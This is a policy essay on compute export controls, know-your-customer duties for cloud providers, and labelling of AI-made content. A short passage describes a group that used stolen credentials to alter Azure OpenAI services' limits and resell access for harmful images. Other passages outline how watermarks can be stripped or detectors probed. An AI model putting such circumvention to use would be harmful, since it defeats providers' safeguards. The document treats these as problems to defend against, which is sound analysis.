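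Most customers face no such inquiry. The student in Lisbon who would have had to prove her identity under the 2024 draft can rent her server without an inquiry, and so can a small company in Shenzhen that needs 50 chips. In this respect the bureau followed Egan and Heim's recommendation to check a few large customers thoroughly. Someone who wants to use a model for fraud or hacking is also unaffected if the company renting the chips has its headquarters in France, for example, and no parent in a listed country. But a Chinese hospital group that wants 1,000 chips to look for tumours in scans is covered. The test depends on nationality and size, and the customer's purpose matters only when an official reviews the licence application or when the customer runs a recommender system.

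That exemption may prove the hardest part to apply. The large Chinese internet companies run recommender systems, and several also train chatbots. An operator can count their chips, but Heim and colleagues found that it usually cannot see what kind of model is running on them. A customer could declare that its chips recommend videos and then train a language model on them at night. The operator would need some way to check, or at least a contract that holds the customer responsible for a false declaration. As under the 2024 draft, ignoring warning signs is no defence, so an operator that accepts an implausible declaration takes a risk.

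The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. A company that buys Nvidia chips for a site in Virginia does not export them, and the bureau's summary refers to "overseas" data centres. If that reading is right, a Chinese company can still rent from a data centre in the United States, where no final rule requires the provider to verify who its foreign customers are. Egan and Heim had started from this case in 2023. The omission is defensible, since American authorities can more easily investigate a data centre on their own territory and shut a customer out, but they can do so only if they learn that the customer is there.

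Shell companies remain a problem because some countries keep poor ownership records and a determined buyer can hide behind a local partner. But the operator has few customers of this size to investigate, and its own supply of chips depends on identifying them correctly.

### Two cases from Microsoft's own cloud

Two episodes in 2025 tested how much a provider learns from knowing its customer. In both of them the provider was Microsoft.

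The first concerned theft. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia, and the following February it named four of the members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group used credentials that customers had left exposed online to enter their accounts for AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The group altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities.

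Stricter identity checks when the accounts were opened would not have helped, because the accounts belonged to genuine businesses. A request made with a stolen key looks the same to the server as one from the customer. Banks rely on monitoring to catch the use of stolen cards, and model providers can do something similar. If a company that uses a model to summarise invoices suddenly asks for thousands of pictures of actresses, automatic filters can flag the change. But this requires the provider to examine customers' requests, which is more intrusive than checking a passport. Microsoft identified members of the group only through an investigation and a lawsuit. After a court let it seize a website central to the operation, members began to blame one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers.

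In the second episode, the customer's identity was not in doubt. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it began a new review with an outside law firm. On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for the unit but continued its other work for the ministry, such as cybersecurity.

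Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's stored data because it respects its customers' privacy. The reviewers relied on the company's own records, such as accounts, contracts and internal messages. These showed how much storage the ministry used and where, but the information about the phone calls came from journalists and their sources. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had used information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

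This is a difficult case for the "know your customer" duty Microsoft proposed in 2023. The duty was to apply to sensitive uses, and mass surveillance is surely one, but a provider that keeps its customers' files private may not find out that a use is sensitive until someone else tells it. The same privacy protects hospitals and newspapers on Azure, and few of them would stay with a provider that read their files to look for abuse. A provider could ask large government customers more questions before signing a contract, and make them promise not to use the service for certain purposes. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, which gave the company grounds to act in September but did not help it discover the problem earlier.

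Cutting off a customer also has limited effect if the customer can move. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. Storage is easy to find elsewhere, so the threat to end service would probably deter the unit less than a company in the middle of a large training run.

### Microsoft's position in 2026

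By the summer of 2026 the government was also using export controls on models. In June the Commerce Department invoked them to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to give early access to GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by the time Nolan (2026) interviewed Smith in July for *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. Smith called the situation "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses cannot plan without rules.

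Smith thought the government was right to act on what it knew about Fable, but said its only tool was export control. The vetting of OpenAI's partners was in effect a "know your customer" check for a highly capable model, much as KY3C had envisaged, except that the government chose the customers and did not publish its criteria. Foreign buyers had also seen Washington switch off an American product overnight, and Smith said people would not buy American services without confidence in "continuity of supply".

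In the interview he still supported one part of the 2023 licensing proposal, the assessment of frontier models before release. In Nolan's account, he did not ask for a licensing agency, licensed data centres or customer checks by providers. He wanted the government to have the tools it needs but not to be "heavy-handed". His position is compatible with a much lighter system than the one Microsoft proposed in 2023, because a government can require a company to submit a model for testing without requiring a licence to develop it. It does not prove that Microsoft has given up on licensing.

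The November rule addresses part of Smith's complaint by giving data centres a number, a deadline and a list of countries. It does not cover the models, and companies had no chance to comment before it took effect.

In October 2026 Smith told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI, and he called for global AI rules with Britain in the lead, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. His proposals included incident reports and an emergency brake for developers, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. He wanted the law to require the reports, according to The Jerusalem Post in *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*.

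The brake has a precedent in the Blueprint's safeguards for AI systems that control power grids. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, unlike the reports on large training runs that Microsoft suggested in 2023. Neither the brake nor incident reporting is one of KY3C's three duties, and a developer could comply with both without using a licensed data centre or knowing who its customers are.

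## Labels for AI-made content, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft promised to start on "know your content" without waiting for a law, by signing images from Bing Image Creator and Designer. In July 2023 it was among the first companies to promise the White House to use provenance data or watermarks on AI-made sound and pictures, as Smith told the Senate in September. A year later, Smith asked Congress to require provenance tools from every company that provides a generative AI system, but no longer from deployers. The change makes sense because a provider can mark a file as the system generates it, before a user can leave the label off.

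### How a file carries its label

Suppose someone asks Designer for a picture of a flooded street. Under the C2PA standard, Microsoft's server writes a short statement of the picture's origin, for example that an AI system made it on a certain date. The server also computes a hash of the picture, a short code derived from the file's data that changes if even one pixel does. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key and puts the signed package, called a manifest, into the image file.

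A viewer's software can then check that the signature is valid, that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and that the hash in the manifest matches one computed from the picture. If all three checks pass, the statement comes from Microsoft and nobody has changed the picture since it was signed. A signer can still sign a false statement, so the viewer also has to trust the signer.

A program adds an invisible watermark by slightly changing a picture's pixels in a pattern too faint to see. A matching decoder can often read the pattern even after someone has altered the image. The watermark may carry only a reference number, which points to a fuller record in the provider's database. A third method, fingerprinting, adds nothing to the file. The provider stores a looser kind of hash that survives small edits, and later checks other images for a match. Unrelated pictures sometimes match,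 so a person has to review the results.

### From the generator to the social network

The user now posts the flood picture. If she posts a screenshot, the new file has no manifest. If she uploads the original, the social network may delete the manifest along with the file's other metadata. Many networks also compress pictures, which changes the data, so a surviving manifest would no longer match unless the network signed a new one.

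The watermark may survive all this and lead a checker back to the manifest in Microsoft's database. If the network removed the manifest but didn't change the picture, the hashes match and the check is as reliable as one on the original. If the network compressed the picture, the hashes don't match, and the checker can't be sure that nobody has edited the scene. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft staff (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), advised against showing the public such uncertain results but supported giving them to investigators.

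Young and colleagues also counted the results a checker could get if a provider used all three methods and signed files on a secure server. Of 60 possible combinations, 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 had either an intact manifest or a watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The combinations are not equally common, so this does not mean that a third of real files pass. They expected most files to have no usable record until more companies adopt C2PA.

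Platforms may not show a provenance record even when it arrives intact. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real, and they had to open the video's description to find it. The same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that Instagram, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube and Microsoft's LinkedIn had correctly labelled about 30% of more than 500 AI-made test posts. Both tests predate the European and Californian rules, but they suggest that in 2025 the weakest point was the platform rather than the generator.

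A picture without a label may therefore be a photograph, or an AI image that lost its manifest or came from a tool that never added one. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers thought the false headlines without warnings were more accurate than when no headlines carried them. If labels on AI images work the same way, labelling only some of the images could make the rest more convincing.

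A label can also mislead when it is present. Young and colleagues described an attacker who takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to erase a trivial detail. The tool correctly records that AI altered the picture, and a crude checker displays "AI-generated" on a photograph of a real event. A better checker would show the original and mark the altered area. In the reverse attack, someone removes the marks from an AI image and signs it with a certificate stolen from a camera. That works until somebody reports the theft and the certificate is removed from the trusted list.

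### Who has to label

China required labels before Microsoft proposed them. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to mark AI-made content and forbid anyone to remove the marks. More detailed measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put a hidden mark in the file's metadata and a visible or audible one on content that could mislead people. Social networks must look for the hidden marks and warn viewers when they find one or suspect that AI made the content. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, which makes it harder for the public to tell that the content is AI-made. The provider must then know its customer, in KY3C's terms, by keeping a record of who received the copy for at least six months.

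Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a deepfake as a hobby has no duty under Article 50 to disclose it.

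These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones, as Jarovsky (2026) explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

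In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. It has 190 signatories, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Enforcement has barely begun. According to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), the EU was still working on common technical standards for the marks on the day the extension ended, and Poland's enforcement office, the first in the EU to be fully set up, had been open for five weeks.

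California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned. It covers images, video and audio but not text. The version that took effect required providers to embed in every file a hidden disclosure giving the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer users an optional visible label and give the public a free tool for detecting their content. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

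The Act at first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Senate Bill 1000, an amendment of 30 September, removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The bill's August draft would also have dropped the visible label and replaced the detection tool with one that only verifies disclosures. Public detectors carry a security risk, because an attacker can keep altering a picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

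From 1 January 2027, California will also require large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users, which addresses the failure that the Washington Post and Indicator found. It will bar websites from knowingly offering for download any AI system that fails to embed the hidden disclosure. This partly addresses the problem of open models, which Smith left unsolved in 2023, but a person who runs such a model at home may still be able to switch the disclosure off.

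All three sets of rules go further than Microsoft's proposal, which required labels only in important or risky cases. They require hidden marks on a picture of a cat as well as on a fake speech by a minister. The broad rule is probably more practical, because a generator can't determine how a picture will be used, and marking every file automatically is easier than judging each one. Europe's duty to disclose deepfakes openly is closer to what Smith asked for, both in its focus on deceptive content and in the people it binds.

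### Do labels change what people believe?

A hidden mark tells a viewer nothing if their software doesn't display it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, called this "Machine-Only Transparency", where a provider can comply fully with Europe's marking rule but a person who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The experiments on belief concern visible labels.

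In two survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientist Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images with various labels. Every label made people less likely to believe the accompanying claim. A label stating only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with it, while labels warning that the content might mislead had a larger effect.

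Labels also reduce trust in accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A newspaper that labels an accurate AI-made illustration may therefore lose some credibility.

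Labeling an argument as AI-made may not change how persuasive it is. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages persuaded them just as much. This makes sense because the quality of an argument for a tax, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it. Labels matter more for something like a photograph of a flood, which is evidence only if a camera took it. Microsoft's 2023 proposal concentrated on audio and video, where labels are most useful.

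Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the US midterm elections by 11 October. More than 70% of them did not disclose the AI use. The real share may be higher, since researchers can more easily find videos that carry a disclosure. Some of the AI use was harmless, such as replacing stock footage. But the makers were identifiable political advertisers, and without a general federal duty to disclose, most of them chose not to. California's Act doesn't require advertisers to display a disclosure either, so a campaign could use a fully compliant generator and still publish a video without one.

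### Objections to compulsory labels

Visible labels can interfere with free expression. In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, challenged a separate California law on election deepfakes. The law allowed such parodies only with a disclosure in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, finding that the notice would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. A hidden mark avoids this problem because it doesn't change how the picture looks. The EU only requires makers of obvious satire and art to disclose AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work. It is hard to see how a law could protect parody much better and still require visible labels on deceptive videos, since an unlabeled parody can deceive people once someone reposts it out of context.

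The privacy objection is that a file's history may expose the person who made it. A label for an AI image doesn't need a name, and Young and colleagues would make including a person's identity optional. But California's hidden disclosure includes a unique identifier for each file, which a provider that keeps logs could probably match to an account. The risk is greater for real photographs, where the police might use a signature to find a protester. Microsoft has published a prototype for signing files without revealing the signer, but neither the EU's marking rule nor California's Act requires anyone to use it.

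The most serious difficulty is makers who ignore the rules. California's Act requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues replied that novices can easily remove visible marks and that skilled attackers can remove the best invisible ones. The winning team in a 2024 competition removed invisible marks almost perfectly, with little damage to the images. A fraudster can also use an open model that adds no mark. Microsoft's researchers did not expect labels to stop such people, and for some kinds of harm they expected little benefit from any of the three methods. Labels are more useful against careless sharing and people who use mainstream tools without trying to hide it.

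Young and colleagues gave more weight to marking authentic material, so that people can check where a news photograph came from. Several cameras and phones already sign their pictures, and from 2028 California will require new recording devices to offer this. The method is weaker on an offline camera than on a Microsoft server, because the camera's owner has the device and may be able to extract its key. Young and colleagues therefore wanted secure hardware in cameras, and certificates that show how well a device protects its key. The Decoder noted in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its researchers' recommendations. If viewers come to expect signatures, they may also dismiss genuine footage that lacks one, such as a video of police violence that a bystander filmed on an old phone.
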